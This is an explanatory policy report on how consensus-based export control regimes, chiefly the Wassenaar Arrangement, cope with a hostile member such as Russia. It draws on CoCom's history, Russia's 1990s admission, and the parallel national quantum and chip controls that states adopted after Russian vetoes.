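# Multilateral compute controls when a member becomes an adversary

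## How export control regimes work and what a hostile member can do to them

An export control regime is an informal group of supplier states that agree which goods, software and technology to control and on what criteria, while each state licenses exports under its own law. The four existing regimes cover nuclear technology, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and conventional arms together with dual-use items, which are civilian products that also have military uses. Some governments now also apply export controls to compute, which is the hardware, chiefly advanced AI chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models.

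All four regimes decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision by objecting. This works tolerably when members want roughly the same thing, but much less well when the group includes a hostile member, a state that keeps its seat while acting against the regime's purpose or the security of most other members. Russia belongs to three of the four regimes, and most of its fellow members have regarded it as hostile since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

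States have two practical reasons to coordinate export controls, which Casey (2023) set out for the US Congress in *Export Controls—International Coordination*. A control achieves little if the buyer can get the same goods from someone else, and a state that refuses a sale alone loses the business to a foreign competitor.

| Regime | Founded | Scope | Members | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
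| Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) | 1975 | Nuclear and nuclear-related material, equipment and technology | 48 | Yes | Yes |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Items useful for chemical and biological weapons | 43 | No | No |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | 1987 | Missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction, and related items | 35 | Yes | No |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods and technologies | 42 | Yes | No |

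The counts for the NSG, the MTCR and Wassenaar are from the end of 2023 and come from Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes*, which dates the NSG to 1974, the year of the Indian nuclear test that prompted it. The Australia Group (2026) counted 42 countries and the European Union at its June plenary. In the 2000s, China applied to the three regimes it does not belong to, but the applications stalled because members worried about its proliferation record, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

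The regimes' guidelines and lists are not treaty law, and Brockmann and Héau describe them as "politically rather than legally binding". Casey notes that US presidents never sought Congress's formal approval to join because there was no legal commitment to approve. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, adds that Wassenaar has no formal mechanism to enforce compliance. A member that breaks its commitments may break no law, and the other members have no court to take it to.

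A state can also formally undertake to follow a regime's guidelines and lists without joining, which makes it an adherent. The MTCR created a formal procedure for this in 2014 and had four adherents by the end of 2023: Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia. They get briefings on list changes and meetings with the chair, but no vote. Many other states simply copy the lists, which extends the regimes' reach well beyond their members.

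### One item, from proposal to licence

In December 2021 the Wassenaar members agreed to control software specially designed for developing chips with "gate-all-around" transistors. In these transistors the gate, which switches the current on and off, completely surrounds the channel the current flows through. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022), the rule that brought the control into American law, calls this design key to making chips at 3 nanometres and below, the industry's label for its most advanced generations.

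A control like this starts when one or more governments submit and justify a draft entry for the control list, the agreed technical list of items whose export needs a licence. National specialists then debate the draft in Wassenaar's Experts Group. Griffiths, who headed the secretariat at the time, gave the criteria in *Wassenaar Arrangement Updates* (2020). A dual-use item should be a major or key element of some conventional military capability. Members also consider whether buyers can get the item from non-member countries, whether it can be specified objectively, whether the control could be enforced in practice, and whether an existing control already covers it.

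Changing a control list is slow even when members are on good terms. Brockmann (2019), in *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls*, found that a change frequently takes two to four years. Griffiths reported that members agreed to about 52 per cent of 102 proposals in the 2019 round, so nearly half did not get through in an ordinary year, more than two years before the invasion. A stalled proposal is therefore weak evidence of sabotage on its own.

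Proposals that survive the earlier stages go to the plenary, the annual meeting of all members, usually held in December. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) require consensus for all decisions, including the admission of new members. The World Trade Organization's *International export regulations and controls* lists both Russia and Ukraine as founding members. Both delegations therefore had to let the design-software control through, which they did about two months before Russia invaded Ukraine.

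An agreement at the plenary has no effect on exports until governments write it into their own law. Washington published its rule in August 2022, and the software control took effect on 14 October, ten months after the plenary. The delay was partly deliberate, because the bureau wanted industry's comments first. Design tools come in modules that serve many kinds of chip, so it is hard to tell which of them are "specially designed" for one kind of transistor. The European Union is no faster. In September 2026 it updated its common list to match the regimes' 2025 decisions, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

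Once the control is law, an exporter who wants to send the software to a destination that the rule covers must apply for a licence, unless an exception applies. A national official then considers the buyer and the stated use and decides whether to grant the licence. Wassenaar leaves that decision entirely to the exporting state. If the state refuses, it may have to send its fellow members a denial notice, which reports the refusal so that they do not supply the item instead. Wassenaar members report refusals for ordinary dual-use items in bulk twice a year. For items on two shorter lists, "sensitive" and "very sensitive", they report each refusal separately within 60 days. Such a notice gives the item and quantity, the names and addresses of the consignee, any middlemen and the end user, the stated use, and the reason for the refusal.

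The notice does not prevent another Wassenaar member from approving the sale that the first one refused. A member that does so must tell the others, again within 60 days, if the item is sensitive and the refusal is less than three years old. The other regimes go further. Under what Brockmann calls "no undercut" policies, a member consults the state that refused an export before approving the same one.

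Wassenaar's notices also cover only exports to non-members, so a member that refuses to sell to another member doesn't have to notify anyone. The procedure is suited to dangerous buyers outside the regime and doesn't help when the dangerous buyer is a member who can read everyone else's notices.

### Why compute can be controlled

Unlike rifles, which many countries can make, advanced AI chips depend on a few companies at almost every step of production. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading designs. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. ASML in the Netherlands is the only commercial supplier of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns. Each of these steps is a chokepoint,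 meaning that one or a few suppliers dominate it and refusing supply there stops the steps that follow. The finished hardware is also hard to hide in bulk. A data centre large enough to train a leading model can draw as much electricity as a city, and it shows up in satellite images and local grid records. Small numbers of chips are easier to hide because a few fit in a suitcase, and design files can be sent electronically.

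In a consensus body, every member has a veto, whether or not it holds a chokepoint. Russia makes no advanced AI chips, but it can block a Wassenaar chip control as easily as the Netherlands can. The few states that do hold chokepoints can restrict chips without the other members far more easily than small-arms exporters could restrict small arms, and today's chip controls among allies depend on this. But any state that holds a chokepoint can use it against others. SIPRI describes how China acquired one in critical minerals and used it to retaliate against American export controls and tariffs, and to punish Japan for remarks about Taiwan.

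### Five things a hostile member can do

A hostile member's most visible option is to veto decisions, including list changes, the choice of a chair, public statements and the admission of new members. Russia has blocked new list entries in all three of its regimes, according to SIPRI. The NSG's governments could not agree on even a press statement in 2022 or in 2023. But removing an entry from a list also needs consensus, so a hostile member can stop the list from growing but cannot shorten it on its own. A hostile member is also hard to expel. Wassenaar's founding text sets out how a state joins but contains no procedure for expelling one, and if expulsion required consensus, the state would have to agree to its own removal.

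A hostile member can also read what the others share. It learns from denial notices which buyers other governments distrust, which middlemen they have identified, and why. It learns from expert meetings which technologies its rivals consider militarily important, and at what level of performance they start to worry. Wassenaar's confidentiality rule doesn't prevent this, because it keeps information only from outsiders. Brockmann found in 2019 that states often withheld information from the regime if they thought it too sensitive for particular members, and shared it with close partners instead. A sharper conflict presumably makes this more common. Withholding protects the secret, but the members left out never see information they might have used to stop a shipment.

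A hostile member that makes the goods itself can also export what other members refuse to sell, and Wassenaar's rules let it do so without breaking a commitment. It can use denial notices to find customers, since each notice names a buyer who wants the item and has just been refused it.

A less obvious risk is that a hostile member could use the regime's name. Wassenaar's chair passes to a different state every year, and South Korea holds it for 2026, according to a chair's statement on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Chairs do more than run meetings. During Switzerland's term as chair of the MTCR, it led visits to Singapore and Malaysia, and the regime's chair briefed the EU and NATO. When Brazil took over in late 2023, it announced that it would seek a balance between controlling missile technology and the right of states to obtain it for legitimate purposes. That is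 a respectable position, but it shows how freely a chair can promote its own state's priorities, and a hostile chair would have the same freedom. Even a member that doesn't hold the chair can cite its membership as proof that it is a responsible exporter.

Finally, a member keeps what it received while the others trusted it. Members were never obliged to sell to each other, but a good record in the regime counted in a buyer's favour. A state that was in good standing for years may therefore hold machines, software and know-how that it would not get today. Later decisions cannot recover these, and chips already running in a data centre keep working even if the government that licensed their export reverses its decision.

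### Four tests

How badly these harms hurt depends on what the body can still do once a member has turned. The same four questions apply to any body that has been through it:

1. Could it update its rules?
2. Could its members share information safely?
3. Could they deny goods to the member that had turned?
4. Could it keep the others inside?

A regime can partly pass the first test, which is keeping its rules up to date. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter of SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, reports that the regimes still made incremental changes to their lists during 2025, while the EU and a growing number of states adopted controls on items that a Russian veto had kept off the Wassenaar list. The latter are plurilateral controls, which willing states adopt in parallel without the agreement of the whole regime. They may protect everyone's security well, but they show the resourcefulness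 of the members and are little evidence that the regime works. A regime that can correct a technical parameter but cannot add a new class of chip has not really kept its rules up to date.

Information exchange among members fails if it continues as before and the adversary reads everything, or if members share nothing, which leaves the adversary nothing to exploit.

Any member can refuse to sell goods to a hostile member, but it is harder for members to do so jointly. Under Wassenaar's founding text, the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". The text also refers to closer cooperation to keep arms and sensitive dual-use items from military use if a state's behaviour becomes "a cause for serious concern to the Participating States". That clause seems to allow joint action against a hostile member, but that member is itself a participating state and is unlikely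 to share the concern.

The fourth test conflicts with the other three. The quickest way to get new rules, safe information and firm denials is to start again in a smaller group without the hostile member. States that don't want to take sides may then drop out or stop following the lists, which would make their goods available to the state that the controls were meant to stop. The size of that loss is hard to predict and depends on the item. For goods with as few makers as advanced chips, it could be quite small, as long as those makers stay.

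A hostile member need not be weak or isolated, and may even be the strongest member. In June 2026, SIPRI called the United States a founding and "until recently" leading member of all four regimes. It described an administration that uses export controls to bargain in trade talks with China, and whose Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025. Losing interest in a regime is very different from turning against it, but a United States that did turn would be a far harder case than Russia. Like Russia, it could block decisions and read what members share. The other members would also lose much of the intelligence they rely on in licensing decisions, and they could hardly use the chip trade as leverage against the country whose companies design most of the chips. For most of them, the urgent problem would be maintaining their own supply of chips.

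## CoCom, a committee with its adversary outside

The United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc and China during the Cold War. CoCom lasted from 1949 to 1994, and Wassenaar adopted much of its method, including the tiered lists. CoCom was far stricter than Wassenaar about sales, because a member that wanted to export an embargoed item to a Communist country needed the consent of every other member. The target countries were not members, so they could not veto decisions.

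CoCom began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. It had fifteen by 1953, including West Germany and Japan, and seventeen after Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989. It had no treaty, and the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that the founders had written their agreement down at all (*Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study for the US Congress). Secrecy helped governments whose voters or laws might not have allowed an open embargo. The delegates, mostly mid-level diplomats and technical specialists, met every week in Paris in the basement of a US embassy annex (Lipson 1999, *The Reincarnation of CoCom*).

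### A veto over individual sales

CoCom kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods with military uses. Most of the arguments were about the industrial list, which had three grades. Members agreed not to sell top-grade goods to Communist countries unless the committee granted an exception. They could sell second-grade goods up to a set quantity, and third-grade goods if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958. It had around 150 items for most of the 1970s.

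A firm that wanted an exception applied through its own government, and all the other governments then reviewed the request and usually approved it. Of 1,087 requests in 1977, members rejected 31, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. American firms had filed 419 of the requests, probably because they led the world in computers, which made up most of the trade that CoCom approved by exception. The United States was also the slowest reviewer. Members were supposed to answer within 18 days, but the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that some American officials didn't know there was a deadline. Some allies suspected that the delays were meant to hold up competitors.

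CoCom members had to agree unanimously to add an item to the embargo list or to grant an exception for a listed one. A single veto could therefore leave an unlisted item free for everyone to sell or keep a listed item under embargo, so the strictest member got its way on individual sales. According to a declassified CIA paper on the unanimity rule, the rule strengthened CoCom when members agreed about the extent of controls, but let any one of them block business when their interests diverged.

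A government could override a CoCom refusal by declaring a "national interest exception", but a State Department official counted only about a dozen of these in thirty years. More often, governments kept awkward cases out of the committee. When Britain first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China, it raised the matter directly with other governments instead.

### Britain and the China list

During the Korean War the members set up a separate China Committee, which restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet bloc. After the war most of them wanted to end this "China differential", and they weakened it through exceptions. In early 1957 Kalijarvi told the US Secretary of State, in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*, that members had put forward exceptions worth $3 million in 1954, $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million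 in 1956. The United States nevertheless asked its partners that January to tighten controls.

In January 1957 the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, still told Parliament that Britain could relax the China controls only in consultation with its allies, according to Hansard (1957), the parliamentary record. On 30 May, after three weeks of talks in the China Committee, Lloyd announced that Britain would use the same lists for China as for the Soviet bloc (Hansard). Within days the government told Parliament it would license for China anything that needed no licence for the Soviet bloc. The differential ended that year. The material stakes were modest. The CIA estimated that China could save about $35 million in prices and transport if the controls on it fell to the Soviet level.

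An American veto could not stop Britain from dropping a list, because each government licensed its own exports. But Lloyd also promised to keep cooperating in controls on both China and the Soviet bloc, and Britain stayed in CoCom. The committee could survive this quarrel because it was about how much to deny a common adversary.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules was a sale by Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company. In April 1981 it supplied the Soviet Union with four milling machines for $17.4 million. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Case* describes them as two storeys high, able to shape propellers thirty feet across, and computer-controlled on nine axes at once. The breach did not involve a veto. Toshiba Machine, which worked with a Norwegian firm, Kongsberg, told Japan's trade ministry that the machines were a simpler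 model that CoCom allowed and were for a civilian plant. The machines helped to make Soviet submarines quieter and harder for NATO to track.

Because the ministry believed it was licensing a permitted product, no other member had a chance to object. The CIA paper on unanimity had called CoCom's reliance on exporters to report honestly to their own governments perhaps the greatest limitation on its effectiveness.

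The truth took about six years to come out. Norway admitted violations in early 1987, and Japan did so by July, after what the CIA's *The Toshiba Case* calls months of "foot-dragging". In March 1988 a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, some American politicians had already invited the press to watch them smash a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer. The Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988 then banned imports of Toshiba Machine's products for three years, but exempted contracts from before 30 June 1987. It also provided for sanctions against firms that committed serious violations after August 1988, and that section is still in the U.S. Code.

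CoCom could not punish anyone. Japan and Norway had to strengthen their own laws, which US officials thought too weak for an offence of this size. The heaviest pressure came from US control over access to the American market. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) argue in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that such pressure caused political crises in the alliances it was meant to support, and it has returned in modified form with today's chip controls.

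### Why unanimity was workable

US aid is the obvious explanation for the allies' cooperation. In 1949 Western Europe received about $6.3 billion in aid, while its trade with Eastern Europe came to only $1.8 billion. Under the US Battle Act, countries that shipped restricted goods to the Communist bloc could lose that aid. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this leverage had created CoCom and held it together in its early years.

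However, no country ever lost its aid. The president could waive the penalty, and CoCom's exceptions gave him a reason to. According to Lipson's summary, Mastanduno's earlier history, *Economic Containment* (1992), concluded that the Europeans never found the threat credible because they knew Washington cared more about their recovery than about the embargo. By 1955 the trade was larger than the aid, and CoCom continued for nearly forty more years. So aid may have helped start CoCom, but it can't explain why the committee lasted.

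Mastanduno put more weight on the Korean War, which brought the allies' views of the Soviet threat closer together. The embargo list tripled in the two years to November 1951 and shrank after the fighting stopped, which fits this account. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States persuaded its partners to adopt a no-exceptions policy, according to a National Academies report.

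The members also got smaller benefits from CoCom. Japan could cite the list when refusing awkward requests from Moscow or Beijing, and some West German officials believed that the committee restrained Japanese exporters. Because of the exceptions procedure, firms seldom lost a sale because their country was a member.

The shared adversary seems the best explanation of why CoCom lasted, and the side benefits explain why members put up with the irritation. Even in France, which other members accused of the most violations, no official interviewed by the Office of Technology Assessment questioned the need to control weapons exports to Communist countries. A government that wants to sell a few more computers can hold a veto fairly safely, but giving one to the government that the controls target is much more dangerous.

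It is harder to say how much CoCom denied the Soviet Union. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Lind and Mastanduno cite his estimate but think the inefficiency of the Soviet economy, which struggled to absorb the technology it did obtain, was perhaps more important than the controls.

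### The price of Russia's seat

By the early 1990s CoCom was restricting trade with governments that the West wanted to help. At first its members tried a cooperation forum for countries undergoing major reform. According to Nonproarchive's *Page 156 from FCO 177-654* (2023), a summary of a British Foreign Office file, countries that set up effective export controls would have restrictions eased in stages and could eventually come off the list of targets.

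On 16 November 1993 the seventeen members agreed to close CoCom and negotiate a successor, and the committee ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. Lipson gives several reasons for the closure, including commercial competition and resentment of American dominance. He thinks perhaps the most important was Washington's belief that the embargo was holding back market reform in Russia and the conversion of its arms industry to civilian work. The members had to decide on what terms Russia could join the successor.

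Washington wanted Russia to stop selling arms to Iran. The White House's *Second Expanded Bilateral Session with President Boris Yeltsin of Russia* (1994) records a meeting in the Kremlin on 14 January 1994, at which Bill Clinton argued that membership would be worth far more to Russia than arms sales to Iran, Libya, Iraq and North Korea. Lynn Davis, the State Department official responsible for the issue, put that year's Russian deliveries to Iran at $600 million, including advanced fighter aircraft and tanks. Boris Yeltsin replied that cancelling the contracts would cost Russia $4.3 billion in penalties.

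When the two presidents met again on 27 September, Yeltsin had lowered his figure for the penalties to $500 million. He offered to honour the old contracts, disclose them and sign no new ones, and he insisted that Russia help design the new regime as an equal, according to the Clinton Library's *Meeting with President Boris Yeltsin* (1994). American officials warned almost at once that the promise might contain loopholes large enough to make it meaningless, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Yeltsin Pledges to End Arms Sales to Iran* (1994).

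In December 1994 the talks stalled over Russia's arms sales to Iran. The United States reportedly pressed its partners to found the regime without Russia. The Europeans refused because they thought a regime without such a large arms supplier could be neither effective nor legitimate. They and Japan were willing to admit Russia first and settle the dispute over the sales later.

Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin settled the terms in a confidential memorandum in June 1995. Russia would sign no new arms contracts with Iran and would finish its existing deliveries by the end of 1999. It also gave Washington a list of those deliveries, so that Russia couldn't pass off later sales as old ones. The list reportedly included tanks, torpedoes and a Kilo-class submarine (Arms Control Association, *Congress Levies Accusations on Gore-Chernomyrdin Deal*). In return, the United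 States supported Russia as a founding member and agreed to take "appropriate steps" to avoid penalties on the listed deliveries.

### What the founders gave up

The first plenary, in April 1996, nearly ended the project. Russia and the other delegations disagreed about when a member should report a sale that another member had already refused. Most wanted members to give notice when they issued the licence, while Russia wanted to wait until after the sale. According to a later account quoted by Lipson, Moscow insisted on using other members' denial notices to find customers of its own. The United States refused to set up a secretariat until Russia gave way, which it did in July. Thirty-three states then founded the Wassenaar Arrangement.

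| | CoCom | Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Soviet bloc and China | No named state |
| Changing the list | All members must agree | All members must agree |
| Selling a listed item | All members must agree to an embargoed sale to a target | The exporting state decides |
| Notice of sales | Before a sale to a target | After the licence decision, and only for some sales |

Wassenaar's founders dropped the veto over individual exports but kept the veto over additions to the control list. They had little choice about the first, because keeping CoCom's rule with Russia inside would have let Moscow block Western sales, and few of the former members wanted to go on asking Washington's permission. They also couldn't name a target, because members didn't agree on one. The membership criteria called for "responsible" policies towards Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, but these states were a much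 weaker common concern than the Soviet Union had been.

Washington hoped above all that inclusion would restrain Russian sales. John Barker, a State Department official, told the Senate in October 2000 that other suppliers would find it hard to keep refusing Iran if one major supplier resumed sales. His testimony, in Washington File's *State Nonproliferation Official on Russian Arms Talks* (2000), defended the deal during an election campaign, but it is persuasive on this point. Barker also conceded that the United States had "little direct leverage", because it was asking Russia to give up billions of dollars in exchange for a seat in a group that would restrict its sales further. Lipson, writing in 1999, thought officials who worked together regularly might gradually come to share habits of control, so he favoured engaging states with poor records, such as Belarus.

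Admitting Russia was a reasonable decision given what was known in 1995. Davis had called Russia Iran's major arms supplier, its government wanted partnership with the West, and the Europeans would not go ahead without it. Keeping Russia longer in something like the cooperation forum would have been safer, but others would then have written the rules without Russia, an arrangement Yeltsin had already rejected.

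The founders were wrong to make Russia's admission so hard to reverse. They had heard the warnings about loopholes before they admitted Russia, and had seen the fight over denial notices before they adopted the founding text. Yet they gave Russia a permanent veto over the list in return for a promise that set an end date for old deliveries, made in a separate document that most members had not signed. Lipson's account of the talks mentions no proposal to suspend a member that broke its commitments. Russia might have refused such a clause, and the Europeans might not have insisted on it, but it would have been easier to ask for one before Russia joined.

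The promise did some good. Russia broke it by agreeing to about $200 million of new arms sales to Iran between 1996 and 1999, but this was much less than the $600 million in deliveries that Davis had reported for a single year. Russia also missed the 1999 deadline for finishing the old contracts. *Russia to Bow Out of 1995 Deal Banning Arms Trade With Iran* (Boese, 2000) reports that the Russian foreign minister told Washington in November 2000 that Russia would withdraw from the agreement on 1 December. He blamed American press coverage of the agreement. The United States could still threaten sanctions, but it could no longer withhold the membership it had offered in exchange, and Russia kept its seat and veto.

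## The Wassenaar Arrangement under a Russian veto

Nine months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, including Russia and Ukraine, held their annual plenary in Vienna. Governments had submitted 105 proposals to change the control lists, according to SIPRI. The plenary revised the entries on high-performance computers, some lasers and equipment for jamming satellite navigation. It also added entries for supersonic flight technology and certain electric motors that propel submarines. At the end of 2022, Russia was therefore still allowing new items of obvious military interest onto the list.

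Wassenaar announced the results as usual in a statement in the chair's name, which doesn't need Russia's agreement. The MTCR and the NSG normally issue a statement that every member must approve. Neither could agree on one that year, although the MTCR's Swiss chair later published a report on its plenary.

Members were still discussing possible controls on quantum computers and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). SIPRI expected both to need more time "irrespective of the geopolitical situation".

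### Selective vetoes

Russia blocked American proposals on quantum technologies in 2023, according to Brockmann and Héau, who cite a public talk by Alan Estevez, then the under secretary in charge of US export controls. SIPRI's *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies* (2025) says that in late 2023 Russia blocked proposals to list quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's encryption, and their components. Wassenaar's discussions are confidential, so most of what outsiders know about the vetoes comes from Western officials and people who talk to them.

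The Netherlands planned to propose controls on equipment for making advanced chips. Its trade minister said beforehand that consensus was unlikely and that Russia might block the proposal. The plenary of 30 November 2023 still added controls on equipment for producing certain electronic components and clarified the entries on sonar, optical sensors, encryption and some rocket propulsion technologies.

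The next two years followed the same pattern. Members met in December 2024 under an Italian chair and made incremental changes, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records that a year later, under Japan, they updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and deleted entries on certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance. Russia had to consent to the deletions too. Several proposed additions failed again, which SIPRI attributes to a Russian veto.

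Russia has vetoed additions to the list selectively since the invasion, and its vetoes have affected the newest computing technologies most. Some law firms and trade publications describe a more complete blockade than the new entries of 2022 and 2023 support. Mondaq's *The UK continues to expand its controls on emerging technologies*, for example, says Russia has consistently vetoed additions since the invasion.

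Russia also has a say in who runs the regime. Brockmann and Héau found that in 2023 very few states seemed acceptable to Russia as chairs in all three regimes it belongs to. Wassenaar has nevertheless had a new chair each year, from Ireland to India, Italy, Japan and South Korea. All of these except India have imposed sanctions on Russia. The Netherlands, whose equipment proposal seemed certain to fail, chairs the Experts Group.

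No state has joined the Arrangement since India in 2017, and the 2025 plenary only "reviewed the progress" of pending applications. Any member can block an applicant, but no state had joined in the four years before Russia invaded Ukraine either.

In August 2026 the head of the Wassenaar secretariat, György Molnár, told a meeting of the Arms Trade Treaty's members that the control lists were "a public good" open to all countries. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026) counted 45 partner countries with which the regime holds regular talks, and he didn't mention the vetoes. Wassenaar's members scheduled their thirtieth-anniversary plenary for December 2026 in Vienna.

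### How much of the delay was Russia's doing

Wassenaar was slow before the invasion, so a Russian veto is not the only possible reason an item is missing from its control list. Some of the delay on quantum computers began in Washington, where the US government proposed a classification for them in 2021 but failed to put it into force for years. Lawfare, an American legal and policy publication, attributed this to reported problems coordinating the agencies involved and to fear that acting alone would slow American research and hurt American firms.

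The timing of the national controls that followed nevertheless points to Russia. France imposed a control on quantum computers two months after the failed plenary, and Britain followed a month later with the same technical limits. Governments are unlikely to work out matching limits in a few weeks, so the specialists had probably more or less finished the text by November 2023. If so, Russia's objection would have been the main obstacle, though perhaps not the only one, since other members with doubts had no need to voice them once Russia had said no.

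The veto mattered less for chipmaking equipment. Russia could stop chip controls from spreading to the wider membership, but the countries that make the machines could impose their own without Wassenaar's approval. The Dutch government announced national controls in March 2023, before it had proposed anything to Wassenaar, and the United States had been tightening its restrictions on advanced chips for China since 2018. Wassenaar couldn't have adopted the American measures as they stood anyway, because its lists apply to exports in general and don't single out a buyer such as China.

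### Why the others cannot remove Russia

The Wassenaar Arrangement has no expulsion procedure and makes decisions by consensus, so the other members could remove Russia only if Russia agreed. Changing the decision rule first would also require consensus.

Russia has good reasons to stay in the Arrangement. Altynay Junusova and William Reinsch list three in *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS shortly before the December 2024 plenary. Membership supports Russia's international standing, helps it ensure that the regime isn't directed against it, and lets it veto proposals that would harm its interests. They also warn that a campaign to exclude Russia could drive out other members and leave a "minus several" regime. They found few precedents for expelling a state from a multilateral body, and their example is Venezuela's suspension from Mercosur,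 the South American trade bloc.

The other 41 members could leave and immediately found a new group. Because Wassenaar isn't a treaty, nothing in international law would stop them. But many countries' export laws rely on the Wassenaar list, and Junusova and Reinsch argue that dissolving the arrangement could undermine those laws.

American and European officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" at a joint trade and technology meeting in January 2024. They considered excluding Russia or carrying on without its involvement, but reached no conclusion. By then, several governments were turning to the simpler solution of domestically enacting the texts that Russia had blocked.

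### Same text, separate laws

Spain issued a national order controlling exports of quantum computers in May 2023. France followed in February 2024, Britain in March, Canada in June and Germany in July. Each country acted under its own law, but their control lists used nearly the same wording. The lists covered quantum computers with more than 34 qubits and sufficiently low error rates.

Journalists noticed the odd number. According to PC Gamer's *Multiple governments around the world have secretly agreed to restrict the export*, the limits in France, Spain, the Netherlands and Canada matched Britain's word for word. A French embassy spokesperson said the limits came out of multilateral negotiations. WiN-Labor, a laboratory that serves Germany's research network, also inferred in *Export Restrictions for Quantum Computers* (2024) that governments had negotiated in secret. It complained that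 no government had given a valid official reason for the limits, which covered machines too weak for any practical use.

The complaint about openness is fair, though Wassenaar's own deliberations are no more public. Members had drafted the controls within the regime and no longer needed its approval to use them. SIPRI describes a similar pattern for semiconductors and additive manufacturing, where members discussed controls at Wassenaar, failed to adopt them there, and later enacted them as national or EU law.

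The United States published its version on 6 September 2024. It covered quantum computers and the equipment, materials and software that go into them, along with chipmaking equipment, technology for gate-all-around transistors and additive manufacturing. Exporters need a licence for these items unless an exception applies, and the rule created a new exception for countries with an equivalent control. Buyers in those countries can get the items without waiting for an American licence, while buyers elsewhere have to wait and may be refused.

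The exception applies item by item, and not every eligible country qualified for every technology. In late 2024, CSIS counted 24 technologies and eleven eligible countries (Japan, Australia and nine in Europe). Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary responsible, said the aim was to develop controls "alongside like-minded partners".

The dates don't suggest that the exception created the coalition. France, Britain, Italy and Spain had all tightened their controls before the American rule appeared. Japan expanded its controls two days after the rule, far too soon to be a response, although Tokyo may well have known what was coming. The exception mostly rewarded governments that had already acted, and gave them a reason to keep their lists in line with Washington's. It may have had more influence on latecomers such as Norway, which introduced new controls in October. There is also a threat, since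 CSIS notes that Washington may fall back on measures like the foreign direct product rule if partners don't adopt equivalent controls. That rule extends American licensing to goods made abroad with American technology or tools.

This arrangement is faster than Wassenaar, and Russia has no vote in it, but it lacks some of the benefits of a regime. Wassenaar's rules on denial notices apply only to items on Wassenaar's list. If Britain refuses to export something that only its national list covers, those rules don't require it to tell anyone.

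The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026), which summarises a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, describes how differences between national controls affected the supply of dilution refrigerators to China. Many quantum computers need these refrigerators to cool their processors to within a fraction of a degree of absolute zero, and only a handful of firms make them on an industrial scale. Britain refused Oxford Instruments a licence to export equipment to China. The Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences then reportedly got its refrigerators from Bluefors, a Finnish competitor, because Finland's controls were not yet fully in force.

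Finland could still have licensed the sale if the refrigerators had been on the Wassenaar list. But it would already have been preparing to control them, and it should have heard about the British refusal. Parallel national laws leave gaps like this until the slowest government acts.

### The European Union's detour

Such gaps are especially awkward inside the EU, because goods move freely between its member states. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, pointed out that a firm could move an item from a country that controlled it to one that didn't, and export it from there. Since 2021 an EU state has been able to require licences for items on another member state's national list, but it doesn't have to.

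The EU's common control list binds all 27 member countries, so adding the blocked items to it was the obvious remedy. But the list follows the multilateral regimes, so a Russian veto at Wassenaar also blocked the usual way of changing EU law. *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (WorldECR, 2025) reports that the Commission, which is not a member of Wassenaar as individual states are, considers that it has no authority to adopt uniform controls independently of the regimes, except on cyber-surveillance goods.

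Industry groups disagreed about what to do. VDMA, which represents German and European machine builders, wanted Wassenaar's members to enact the proposals whether or not Russia had vetoed them. Two Swedish associations preferred a separate European regime. Governments spent 2024 discussing a Commission proposal for a new legal framework that would let them adopt the blocked controls together, but in July 2025 SIPRI reported that the EU still had no autonomous list.

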